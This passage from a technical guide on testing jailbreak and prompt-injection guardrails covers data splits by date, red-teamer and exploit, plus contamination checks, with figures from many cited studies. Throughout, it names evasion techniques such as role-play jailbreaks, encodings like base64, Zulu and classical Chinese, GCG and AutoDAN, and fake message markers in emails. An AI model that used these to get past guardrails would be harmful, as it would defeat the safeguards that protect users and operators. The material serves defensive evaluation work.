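Yang and colleagues tested a similar idea a year later with ten attack types. Their guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, flags prompts that look unlike its normal training data and then trains on them. For each attack type, they kept 50 prompts for testing and trained on the others one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard trained the same way. Base64 and Zulu took longer. When one guardrail was trained on every training prompt for all ten attacks in turn, it caught 100% of the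 test prompts for each attack.

That result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the test prompts came only from attacks that had already been detected, which excluded those most likely to evade detection. Two examples may be enough for a guardrail to learn a fixed template, but they can hardly teach it what makes a request harmful. Every prompt used for the updates was an attack, and the harmless test prompts were all in ordinary language. A guardrail that had learned to block everything written in Zulu would have done just as well, and only harmless questions in Zulu could have revealed this problem. RapidResponseBench has a similar gap because its harmless prompts are ordinary WildChat conversations, which can't show whether a guardrail now blocks everything in Morse code.

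## Splitting by date of discovery

In all the splits so far, the developer decides what makes an attack new. In a split by date, the attackers decide. The developer trains a guardrail on what people knew by a certain day and tests it on what turned up afterwards:

1. Choose a cut-off date.
2. Train the guardrail, choose its settings and set its threshold using only prompts and labels that were available by that date.
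3. Divide the time after the cut-off into windows, such as months, and record the TPR and FPR in each.
4. Move the cut-off forward by one window, retrain the guardrail from scratch, and test it on the windows that remain.
5. Repeat until only one window is left.

The results form a grid with a row for each cut-off and a column for each window. Each row shows how one guardrail's performance changes over time. The first window after each cut-off shows how well a guardrail does if its developer retrains it regularly. *Drift Happens* (2026), which measures how machine-learning models decay, also fills in the columns before each cut-off, using items held out from those earlier periods, so that every later score has a baseline.

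Testing at several cut-offs matters because a single one can land on an unusual period. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested a detector of attacks on power grids with eight different cut-offs. The detector's F1, averaged over the classes, ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.88. A single cut-off three-quarters of the way through the data gave 0.80.

### Which date to use

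Someone discovers an exploit, someone publishes it, and a researcher later collects a copy. Usually nobody records the discovery date, so the first-seen date has to stand in for it. For example, the encoded copy of the Max prompt from the earlier record was first seen on 3 March 2023 and collected on 10 June. If the cut-off is 1 May, splitting by collection date puts this copy in the test set, even though the exploit was first seen two months before the cut-off and the guardrail may have trained on it.

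The delay between first appearance and collection can be long. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched for archived copies of 9,676 web pages that contained prompt injections in October 2025. Of the pages with archived copies, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier and 65% a year earlier, though not necessarily the same one. A developer who dated these injections by the crawl date would have counted many old attacks as new.

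A developer therefore needs two dates. The date on which a copy became available decides whether it can go in the training set. The first-seen date of its exploit decides whether a test prompt is new. If an exploit e has copies x₁, …, xₙ across all the collections that the developer can search, its first-seen date is

F(e) = minᵢ date(xᵢ),

and a test prompt that uses e is new only if F(e) falls after the cut-off. Searching more collections can move F(e) earlier but never later, so incomplete records make exploits look newer than they are.

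The guardrail has two cut-offs of its own if its developer built it on an existing language model. One is the last date in the data used to train it as a guardrail, and the other is the last date in the underlying model's training data. A clean test window begins after both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out two further problems. A model's developer may have had private access to material before its public date, and once somebody releases a window of test data, later models can train on it. A test window that is clean for one model may not be clean for the next, so the developer has to check the dates separately for each model. (The same check applies when a vendor's benchmark supposedly postdates a released guardrail.)

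### JailbreaksOverTime

The dataset that Piet and colleagues built for this kind of test runs from February to December 2023 and has three sources:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| JailbreakChat | 3,000 jailbreaks made from 74 exploits (the team collected 76, but its sampling never picked two of them) |
| JailbreakHub, a collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites | 900 jailbreaks |
| WildChat | 19,650 harmless prompts |

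The JailbreakChat prompts simulate daily use, because nobody outside the chatbot companies could see which exploits people were really sending. Piet and colleagues retrieved 188 archived snapshots of the site and estimated each exploit's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on every day. They then drew ten exploits for each day. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user, and it picked exploit i with probability

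φᵢ / (φ₁ + … + φₘ),

where m is the number of exploits on the site that day. For a novice, φᵢ is the exploit's net votes. For an experienced user, it is the rate at which those votes are rising. Negative values count as zero.

The other two sources needed cleaning. Many of JailbreakHub's "jailbreaks" were stories that worked for only one request, and the team kept about a third of its 2,674 distinct prompts. They ran WildChat's prompts through a language model, read the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer, and found 54 jailbreaks.

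Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data alone. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test, but its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When they retrained the detector every week on all the data so far, it caught 99.7%. The 95.8% estimates how well a guardrail does if nobody updates it, and the 99.7% how well it does if its training data are never more than a week old.

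The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the following week's prompts, and the team trained the next detector on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as using true labels, because popular exploits changed slowly enough for the detector to keep labelling them correctly. The method was less reliable when the first detector was weak. With only one week of human labels and monthly retraining, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.3%, almost the same as with no retraining (95.5%).

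The retrained detector did far worse on AutoDAN (evolved templates) and GCG (optimised strings), two automated attacks that were absent from the data. Piet and colleagues generated 32 exploits with AutoDAN and 24 with GCG, and paired each with 50 harmful payloads. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful answer and 14% of the GCG prompts that did. Both these prompts and the training jailbreaks contained harmful requests, so the detector had evidently learned to recognise familiar exploits more than harmful requests.

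Retraining a detector on its own labels can't fix this, since whenever it labels an attack harmless, retraining trains it to repeat the mistake. The team's second method, active monitoring, separates a suspected exploit from its payload, tries the exploit with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers them. It caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts.

Researchers published both automated attacks in 2023, early enough for the dataset to include them. Piet and colleagues left them out because they were studying exploits written by people. A split by date can test a guardrail only against the kinds of attack that somebody collected, no matter how recent its windows are.

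### Separating old exploits from new ones

People go on using old exploits for months, so an ordinary date split mixes repeats with novelties. Let q be the share of test attacks whose exploits were first seen after the cut-off. The overall TPR is

TPR = (1 − q) × TPR_old + q × TPR_new.

Suppose that 90% of the attacks in a window are repeats, of which the guardrail catches 99%, and 10% are new, of which it catches 40%. The overall TPR is

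0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40% = 93.1%.

The score looks good, although the guardrail misses most new exploits. A second guardrail that catches 95% of repeats and 75% of new exploits would score about the same, 93.0%, but would clearly be the better choice for an operator worried about new attacks. The score also depends on the mix of repeats and new exploits. If half the attacks in the next window were new, the first guardrail would fall to 69.5% and the second only to 85%, even though both handled each exploit as well as before.

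The same ambiguity affects the rise in misses that Piet and colleagues measured, because their figures pool old and new exploits. Suppose that, at the end of the period, the detector caught every jailbreak that reused an old exploit. If 10% of the jailbreaks used new exploits, a miss rate of 5.5% would mean that it missed 55% of those, which would be a serious weakness. If 80% did, it would have missed only about 7% of them, which would be a minor one.

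Splitting only by date can greatly overstate how well a detector catches new types of attack, as research on network intrusions shows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) split each known type of attack by date, with the earliest 70% for training and the latest 30% for testing, so every test attack was of a familiar type. A random-forest detector caught 99.5% of the test attacks, compared with 100.0% on a random split. When whole types of attack were held out in turn, it caught 69.6% on average. Another detector caught 99.8% of the later familiar attacks but only 37.2% of attacks from the held-out types.

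First-seen filtering fixes this. The developer finds the date each exploit in the test window was first seen, divides the test attacks at the cut-off, and reports q, TPR_old and TPR_new separately. This relies on the grouping of copies described earlier, since an unrecognised copy of Max would count as new. When the cut-off moves forward, the developer must divide the attacks again, because some exploits that counted as new last month now fall before the cut-off.

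The report should also state how many distinct exploits TPR_new covers. If one new exploit becomes popular, it could supply 200 of the 250 new prompts in a window, and TPR_new would then mostly measure detection of that exploit. Computing a detection rate for each exploit and averaging those rates avoids this problem. A new exploit may still belong to an old family. For example, the Vera prompt, in which the model plays an actress who never refuses a question, would pass the filter if someone first posted it in July, even though role-play jailbreaks are older than that. Applying the same filter to families gives a harder test, though most windows will contain few new families or none.

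The dates in JailbreaksOverTime would need correcting before this filter could use them. Piet and colleagues estimated when each JailbreakChat exploit went viral by taking the day its net votes peaked, and they ignored its earlier votes. They also removed 18 JailbreakHub prompts that matched one of these exploits but predated its peak. Removing them kept the simulation consistent, but those prompts are the most useful evidence for first-seen filtering because they show that the exploits already existed. Their detector also started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. The model's original training data may have included many of the 2023 exploits, which could have made the measured decline smaller than it would be for truly new attacks.

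### Rules from malware detection

Researchers who detect malicious software faced these problems earlier. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every item in the training set is older than every item in the test set.
2. Within each test window, the malicious and harmless items come from the same period.
3. The share of malicious items in the test set matches their share in real use.

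Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Two well-known classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 on a random split. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Pendlebury and colleagues explain that a random split usually puts at least one member of each malware family in the training set, whereas a deployed classifier has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

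The second rule prevents a guardrail from telling attacks and harmless prompts apart by their age. If the attacks date from 2023 and the harmless prompts from 2026, a guardrail could learn that any mention of a recent event or product means the prompt is harmless. Breaking the third rule can completely hide a failure, even when the test data is newer than the training data. Under that condition, the weaker classifier, trained on 90% malware, scored 0.96 on a test set that was also 90% malware and 0.30 on one with the realistic 10%.

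JailbreaksOverTime follows the first two rules, since its WildChat prompts come from the same months as its jailbreaks. It doesn't follow the third, because about a sixth of its prompts are jailbreaks. That proportion doesn't affect the TPR or FPR, which is a good reason to report those instead of F1. But at an FPR of 0.1%, more than 99% of the retrained detector's flags would be correct on this dataset, compared with about half if one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak.

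None of the rules requires attacks and harmless prompts to come from the same source. In JailbreaksOverTime, the attacks come from places where people share prompts, and the harmless prompts come from a chatbot's logs. A detector could tell them apart by source, and because that shortcut would work equally well in every month, its scores would look high and stable.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) split malware by first-seen date, and a classifier that reads raw bytes caught 99.92% of it at an FPR of 0.1%. The harmless programs in that test were built with software tools that were also represented in training. When Canale held out one set of tools, the classifier gave 18% of the harmless programs built with them a score above 0.999. It caught no malware at any threshold that kept the FPR at or below 1%. Splitting the malware by date did not prevent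 this, because the shortcut the classifier had learned was in the harmless files.

JailbreakHub allows a similar check. Piet and colleagues discarded its harmless prompts because they came from forums devoted mostly to role-play and world-building, and so did not represent ordinary use. That was sensible for the main test, but a second test using harmless prompts from the same forums and months would show whether the detector was flagging jailbreaks or just the style of the forums.

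To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues propose the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is a score in window k, and there are N windows, then

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σₖ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2,

with k running from 1 to N − 1. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results, so a classifier that is perfect in every window has an AUT of 1. For a guardrail, f should be the TPR at a fixed FPR, with one AUT for old exploits and another for new ones.

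Reports should give monthly scores alongside the AUT, because a single number doesn't show when a guardrail fails. Suppose guardrail A catches 98%, 90%, 80% and 70% of attacks in four successive months, while guardrail B catches 84% every month. A has the higher AUT, 0.847 against 0.84, but B is better from the third month on. A suits a developer who retrains monthly, while B is probably better for one who retrains twice a year. Pendlebury and colleagues saw scores cross in the same way. A deep-learning classifier had the best AUT over two years, at 0.64, but one with an AUT of 0.58 did better in the first few months.

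Regular retraining may not keep scores as steady as it did for Piet and colleagues. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that malware classifiers could remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

### Dated attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to make time coverage their first criterion when choosing a dataset, because no test procedure can restore missing dates. JailbreaksOverTime stops in December 2023, and the large dated collections since then contain prompt injections instead of jailbreaks.

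*LLMail-Inject* (2025) comes from a contest in which teams tried to hijack an email assistant. It has 461,640 submissions, each with a time and a team identifier, and 208,095 unique prompts. A team may have sent many versions of one attack, so a split by date alone could leave some of them on both sides. Developers can use the team identifiers to hold out teams as well.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from web pages that a commercial browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They counted each distinct injection once, at its earliest date in their data. They also counted how often a new combination appeared of the type of attack, its position on the page and its goal:

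| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

The first row is high because every combination is new at the start of a collection. In 2026, about 10 new combinations appeared per 1,000 distinct injections in the first two quarters, and 5 in the third. Attackers were still varying their methods, but these counts probably overstate the number of new methods, because a new combination can be a familiar trick in an unfamiliar part of the page. The data understate novelty in another way, because a page entered the collection only if an existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. The collection is therefore missing the injections that evaded both, which are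 the ones a test on new attacks most needs.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, provide more recent evidence on jailbreaks. They studied a guardrail that the security company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026, and tested it on six threats that got past it between April and June. Three were jailbreak techniques and three were harmful topics that its training had not covered. Sangfor retrained the guardrail after each threat, so each new version met the next threat unprepared, as in a rolling test. The F1 scores, out of 100, were as follows:

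| Threat, in order | Original guardrail | Last version before training on it | First version after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

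Training on earlier threats raised the guardrail's score on the next threat by 3 to 11 points, while training on that threat itself raised it by 11 to 74 points. The retrained guardrail was therefore still much weaker against the next threat than against threats it had trained on. Pooling old and new threats into one score would have hidden this gap.

F1 also doesn't show how the guardrail failed. On role-play, the original version caught 97.4% of attacks but flagged 66.9% of harmless prompts, so it failed by overblocking. On gambling, it caught only 42.6% of harmful requests.

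These scores are probably lower than the guardrail would get on a typical new attack, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that it had already failed to handle. The threats also weren't all new. Role-play jailbreaks were popular in 2023, so April 2026 can't be their first-seen date. The role-play score shows how the guardrail handled an old attack family that its training had not covered well enough.

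## Splitting by red-teamer

A test set made up entirely of exploits that first appeared after the cut-off can still come from the same red-teamers as the training data. Someone who wrote training attacks in March may write more attacks in April, and a guardrail that has learned that person's habits will probably catch the April attacks more easily than a stranger's. To measure how well a guardrail catches strangers' attacks, a developer puts all of each red-teamer's attacks in either the training set or the test set.

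Suppose the woman who invented Max contributes 200 prompts. She always misspells "answer", prefers stage characters to other exploits, and asks mostly about road signs. A guardrail can learn any of these habits. Red-teamers usually write attacks and no harmless prompts, so a guardrail can label a prompt correctly just by recognising its writer, as it can by recognising a dataset that contains only attacks. A habit can also be part of the attack. One team in *LLMail-Inject*, the prompt-injection contest, deliberately wrote "summurize" for "summarize" because such misspellings helped its emails succeed.

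### Deciding who counts as one author

A team that shares its drafts counts as one author, and so does one person with several accounts. The people collecting the attacks can often use sign-in or payment records to link accounts during collection, but rarely a year later.

People who use the same tool or prompt library may also produce attacks with the same wording. Some attacks in *PromptShield* (2025), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, introduce the injected instruction with phrases from a small library. The benchmark uses separate sets of these phrases for training and evaluation, so a detector can't succeed by memorising them.

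If half the red-teamers used one popular tool, treating them all as one author would produce a group too big to split. It is better to give each prompt separate identifiers for the person and the tool, and to hold out both. As with families and payloads, this means discarding prompts that pair a held-out person with a training tool, or the reverse.

The author of an automated attack is the generating model together with its instructions. Attacks that share either one may be similar, so the strictest split holds out both. The instructions can also contain other people's ideas. *LLMail-Inject* used GPT-5.4 to compile a list of techniques and a prompt for writing new attacks from successful attacks in the contest's second phase. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 injections, 90 of which worked on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A developer who trains on those 500 can't treat the second-phase teams as unseen.

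### A few people write most of the attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early collection of 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the rest wrote about 28 each. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y, changing only X and Y. A random split would put these near-copies in both the training and test sets.

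A standard way to measure this concentration is the effective number of authors. If person i wrote a share pᵢ of the attacks, it is

1 / Σᵢ pᵢ².

This equals the number of people when everyone wrote the same amount, and it falls towards 1 as one person's share of the writing approaches 100%. Based on the rounded figures above, Ganguli and colleagues' 324 workers are equivalent to at most about 77 equally productive ones.

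Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, collected 8,360 dialogues from 225 red-teamers, an average of 37 each. They paid by the hour and gave people randomly generated instructions, both of which should discourage mass production. But they don't report how many dialogues each person wrote, and a few people may have written far more than the average. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that five authors had written an average of 388 racist tweets each, but one had written 1,927 and the other four about a dozen between them.

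A few prolific people can dominate either side of a split. Suppose that 22 people write 1,000 attacks. Ann and Ben write 300 each, and the other 20 people write 20 each. Whenever their attacks are new to the guardrail, it catches 95% of Ann's, 50% of Ben's and 80% of everyone else's. (Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much more effective than others, so a spread like this is plausible.) The developer holds out six people at random:

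| People held out | Chance | Test attacks | TPR over all attacks | Mean TPR over people | Ann and Ben's share of training attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six others | 52% | 120 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 68% |
| Ann and five others | 21% | 400 | 91.3% | 82.5% | 50% |
| Ben and five others | 21% | 400 | 57.5% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Ann, Ben and four others | 6% | 680 | 73.4% | 77.5% | 0% |

The usual TPR ranges from 57.5% to 91.3% depending on which red-teamers are in the test set. Averaging the red-teamers' individual TPRs narrows the range to 75–82.5%, so the developer should report that average too and repeat the split with different red-teamers held out.

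Ann and Ben wrote 68% of the training attacks in the first row, which looks the most stable. The guardrail may therefore learn their habits instead of what attacks have in common. Capping everyone at 20 training attacks would cut Ann and Ben's share to 12.5%, but it would also discard 560 of the 880 training attacks.

### Which collections identify their authors

Most developers can't make this kind of split with public jailbreak data. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues (2025) released with *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but it records only each prompt's source, not its author. Ganguli and colleagues give each crowdworker an anonymous number, but their data are better for testing guardrails on harmful requests than on jailbreaks, because the crowdworkers' attacks don't include the role-play attacks that the researchers found on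 their own.

*LLMail-Inject* is the best-documented option for prompt injection. Its first phase had 292 teams, and 110 more joined for the second. Every submission is labelled with its team and phase, and *LLMail-Inject* recommends splitting by both to reduce leakage from near-copies. The dataset probably contains a great many near-copies, since teams in the first phase submitted an average of about 580 distinct prompts each. Those that eventually got past a language model acting as judge had made an average of 506 submissions before their first success. One top-ranked team had a language model repeatedly reword a successful email, and about one in every 10 to 15 versions succeeded.

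Team numbers are useful even when nobody is training a detector. *CourtGuard* (2025) tests a prompt-injection classifier on 5,000 attacks from the contest, sampled at random within each phase. Such a sample represents each team in proportion to its number of submissions, so a few prolific teams could sway the score.

A held-out team's exploits can still appear in the training data, because people copy each other or arrive at the same ideas. Five top-ranked teams described their strategies, and all five had used fake markers that make part of an email look like a separate message or a system's output. Almost any split by team would leave that exploit on both sides. A developer who wants to test on attacks that come from unseen teams and use unseen exploits has to split by exploit as well.

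### Evidence from other kinds of text

No published study seems to train a jailbreak guardrail on attacks from some red-teamers and test it on attacks from others, so nobody knows how much having the same red-teamers in both sets inflates the scores. The closest evidence comes from other text classifiers.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. They trained a language model, BERT, on each dataset without five of its less productive writers and tested it on those five. They compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size, and repeated this for five groups of writers:

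| Dataset | Writers | Change in accuracy on unseen writers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Only OpenBookQA shows a consistent drop. The CommonsenseQA results are mostly noise, since each test had about 100 questions or fewer and the standard deviations were 7 to 11 points.

Accuracy may be lower on a held-out writer's examples because that writer's questions are harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each dataset's five most productive writers one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into training while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA and hardly changed on MNLI. So on the first two datasets, unfamiliarity with the writer had lowered accuracy. The similar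 check in the procedure for attack families also works for red-teamers.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, report a much larger drop. They examined two classifiers of hateful tweets with published F1 scores of 93 and 94 out of 100. Faulty splits had inflated both scores, because one team computed its features from the whole dataset and the other duplicated hateful tweets before dividing the data. Correcting these faults lowered the F1, averaged over the classes, to 73.1 and 79.6. But two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and a random split still put their tweets in both training and test. When no user appeared in both, the scores fell to 43.9 and 34.9.

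Shared users don't explain all of that last drop. The earlier scores are for classifying tweets as sexist, racist or neither, and the later ones are for classifying them as hateful or not. Arango and colleagues also kept at least 85% of each class in training. One of the two prolific users had written 44% of the sexist tweets and the other 96% of the racist ones, so both users had to be in the training set. The classifiers therefore learned about hate speech largely from two people, and they missed 84.6% and 96.5% of the hateful tweets by others. This is a more extreme version of the first row in the Ann and Ben example.

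Arango and colleagues tried to fix the problem by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding 1,430 tweets from a second dataset. With no shared users, the scores rose to 78.4 and 75.8. These scores are probably too high, because every added tweet was hateful, so the classifiers could learn to recognize the second dataset instead of hate. On a third dataset, the share of hateful tweets the classifiers caught rose from about 13% to 64.4% and 87.3%. But much of this apparent improvement came from flagging more tweets of both kinds, as the share of harmless tweets they flagged also rose, from 4.1% and 6.5% to 57.6% and 67.5%.

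Given these studies, having the same authors in training and test data probably inflates guardrail scores too, but the size of the effect may differ. A red-teamer who keeps getting blocked has more reason to vary their writing than someone posting hateful tweets. The classifiers in these studies were also small by current standards. In Geva and colleagues' datasets, the same people wrote examples for every label, but in guardrail data the attacks and harmless prompts usually have different authors. This could make an author's habits even more useful as a shortcut.

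*You Are What You Tweet* (2020) accepts that a few users can distort a hate-speech dataset, but argues that it is legitimate to deliberately use what is known about a user when classifying posts. Similarly, if the same attackers keep returning to a service, information about their habits helps a guardrail, and a split by author would underestimate its performance. Such a split suits an operator who expects mostly new attackers.

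### What else changes with the author

Holding out one person's attacks often holds out a time period as well. One of the top-ranked *LLMail-Inject* teams joined late and had only six days, so all its attacks come from the same week. The contest's second phase had new teams, but it also had later dates, stronger defences and fewer types of task. When the researchers reran their detectors on attacks that had triggered the assistant's email tool, an early text classifier caught 60.4% of those from the first phase and 42.5% of those from the second. The rate for TaskTracker, which uses a model's internal activity, rose from 76.1% to 89.6%. Because so much differed between the phases, neither change shows the effect of new teams alone.

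Red-teamers also differ in their topics. Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose their own, so holding out a worker may also hold out that worker's favourite topics. Weidinger and colleagues assigned each person a random rule to make the chatbot break, which partly separates the person from the topic. However, they assigned half of the attacks on any demographic group to members of that group, so identity still affected who attacked which group. To split cleanly by red-teamer, a collector could give everyone the same mix of attack families and payloads, in random order, over the same weeks.

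Recording who wrote what raises privacy problems. Weidinger and colleagues promised participants that nobody would attribute their words to them. The organisers of one hate-speech dataset refused to tell Arango and colleagues which tweets shared an author, citing European privacy law and arguing that research should focus on language rather than users.

Replacing each author's name with a number is enough to make the split, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity. Geva and colleagues trained a model to recognise the most productive writers from their text alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. Someone could similarly take hundreds of prompts with the same author number and compare them with posts from a named account. A safer option is to divide the authors into ten groups and publish only each prompt's group number. Other developers could then keep every author on one side of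 a split without learning which prompts in a group came from the same person. They couldn't calculate a score for each author, but the collector could still publish how many prompts each person wrote.

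## Testing a guardrail trained by someone else

Every split described so far depends on choosing the training data. Someone who buys a finished guardrail, or evaluates it for others, can't do that. They can choose the test set, but then they have to find out whether the training data included any of the test prompts or close copies of them. If it did, the test is contaminated, and a good score may partly reflect memorization.

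Finding even one copied test item in the training data proves contamination, but failing to find any proves very little. Even developers can overlook contamination in their own data. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a classifier of harmful Polish text. When they audited its training data, they found 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a public benchmark that had seemed ideal for testing it. They had added the benchmark's test sets to the training pool like any other source. They dropped the benchmark, but a buyer who couldn't search the training data would have had no reason to distrust a high score on it.

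### Five checks, cheapest first

1. Read the model card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Note what the guardrail is meant to detect, which datasets its developer used, which language model it builds on and the exact version. Disclosure varies a lot. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes a detector trained on 20 public datasets, with 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 prompt injections. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* mentions only "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities" for Prompt Guard 2, though it points readers to a fuller card.

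2. Search any published training data for the test prompts, using the methods for finding copies described earlier. Include the harmless prompts, because a guardrail can memorise those too.

3. Compare the guardrail's training cut-offs with the dates of the test prompts, as in a split by date. A benchmark's own publication date is weaker evidence, since many benchmarks reuse older prompts.

4. Write new attacks, and harmless prompts to go with them, in the form in which the guardrail will receive text.

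5. Keep some of these prompts private, and retire them once anyone who trains guardrails could have seen them.

### What a search of the training data can find

The developers of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the Russian and English guardrail from the section on transformations, searched 736,803 training texts for items from the benchmarks they report. They first tested the search by planting benchmark items in the training data, and it found them even with a fifth of the text cut off. Four benchmarks turned out to overlap with the training data, so they removed the affected items and scored the guardrail again:

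| Benchmark | Share found in training | Original score | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | TPR 99.9% | Changed by less than 0.1 points |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.823 | 0.823 without exact copies, 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | TPR 80.6% | 78.4% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 about 0.5 | Changed by 0.017 |

The small changes suggest that copied items did little to inflate the scores, but they don't show that the remaining items were unfamiliar. The Russian injections came from a repository that the developers had also used for training, so the 73% without a match may still closely resemble training prompts. Rescoring also couldn't have changed the score on these injections much, because the guardrail missed only 4 of 4,417. Even if all four misses were among the unmatched attacks, it would have caught 99.9% of those.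 The developers warn against treating the 99.9% score as an independent estimate of how well the guardrail generalises.

Translation can hide an overlap almost completely, because the search compares runs of words within one language. The English version of the same injections showed an overlap of only 0.07%.

A search of the training data also cannot show how the developer used a benchmark outside training. Górski and colleagues found none of the 520 prompts from another benchmark, Gadzi Język, in their training data. But they chose their best model by its score on that benchmark, and they acknowledge that this biases the result. A buyer should therefore ask the developer which benchmarks were used in training and which influenced the choice of model or threshold.

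### Familiar inputs without copied attacks

The most thorough audit of released detectors concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu tested fifteen detectors meant to protect AI agents that read emails, bank records and web pages through software tools.

Liu used three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel, banking and office chat. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. BIPIA inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers about computer code.

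The two simulations come with lists of the tool calls that solve each task. Liu first ran those calls without a language model or any attacks, so every output was harmless. Liu then planted an instruction in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching the outputs for the planted text would have missed some attacks, because AgentDojo rearranges line breaks. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu took 62 from a fourth collection, InjecAgent, and put them in product names, which an outside seller could write.

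The table shows the TPR of five of the detectors at an FPR of 1% on each benchmark:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which came thirteenth out of fifteen on AgentDojo. To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of detectors and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, the correlation is

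(C − D) / (C + D),

which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the benchmarks agree on half the pairs. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo agree on 53 of them and disagree on 52, for a correlation of 0.01. The correlation is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of the three is statistically distinguishable from zero, although fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

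PIGuard's published training data help explain its lead on BIPIA. They include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which contain 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half and 31% of its harmless emails. None of the attacks in the test half appear, and the 95.1% comes from that half alone. This meets the usual standard for held-out testing, but the two halves contain similar attacks inserted in the same ways into the same kinds of document. Scoring PIGuard on attacks from both halves gave 97.9%, so holding out the exact attacks made little difference.

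A second comparison tests whether having seen an attack in training helps PIGuard catch it in a new context. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts next to a generic task, never inside a tool's output. In the τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that used one of the other nine. Having seen an attack apparently helped PIGuard little once the surrounding text changed. But nine unseen attacks are a small sample, and they may have been easier to catch, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

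By contrast, Liu found no copies of any benchmark's attacks in Horizon-Labs' public training datasets, yet it had the highest TPR on both simulations. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within PIGuard, because Horizon-Labs and PIGuard also differ in age, size and underlying model. Still, both results suggest that a buyer should worry about attack formats the detector saw in training, as well as copied strings. For an agent that reads calendar entries, the most informative test uses new attacks planted in calendar entries.

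In the audit, Liu also found that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores on every input tested, so a buyer who shortlisted both would have been evaluating the same detector twice.

### When the new prompts are harder

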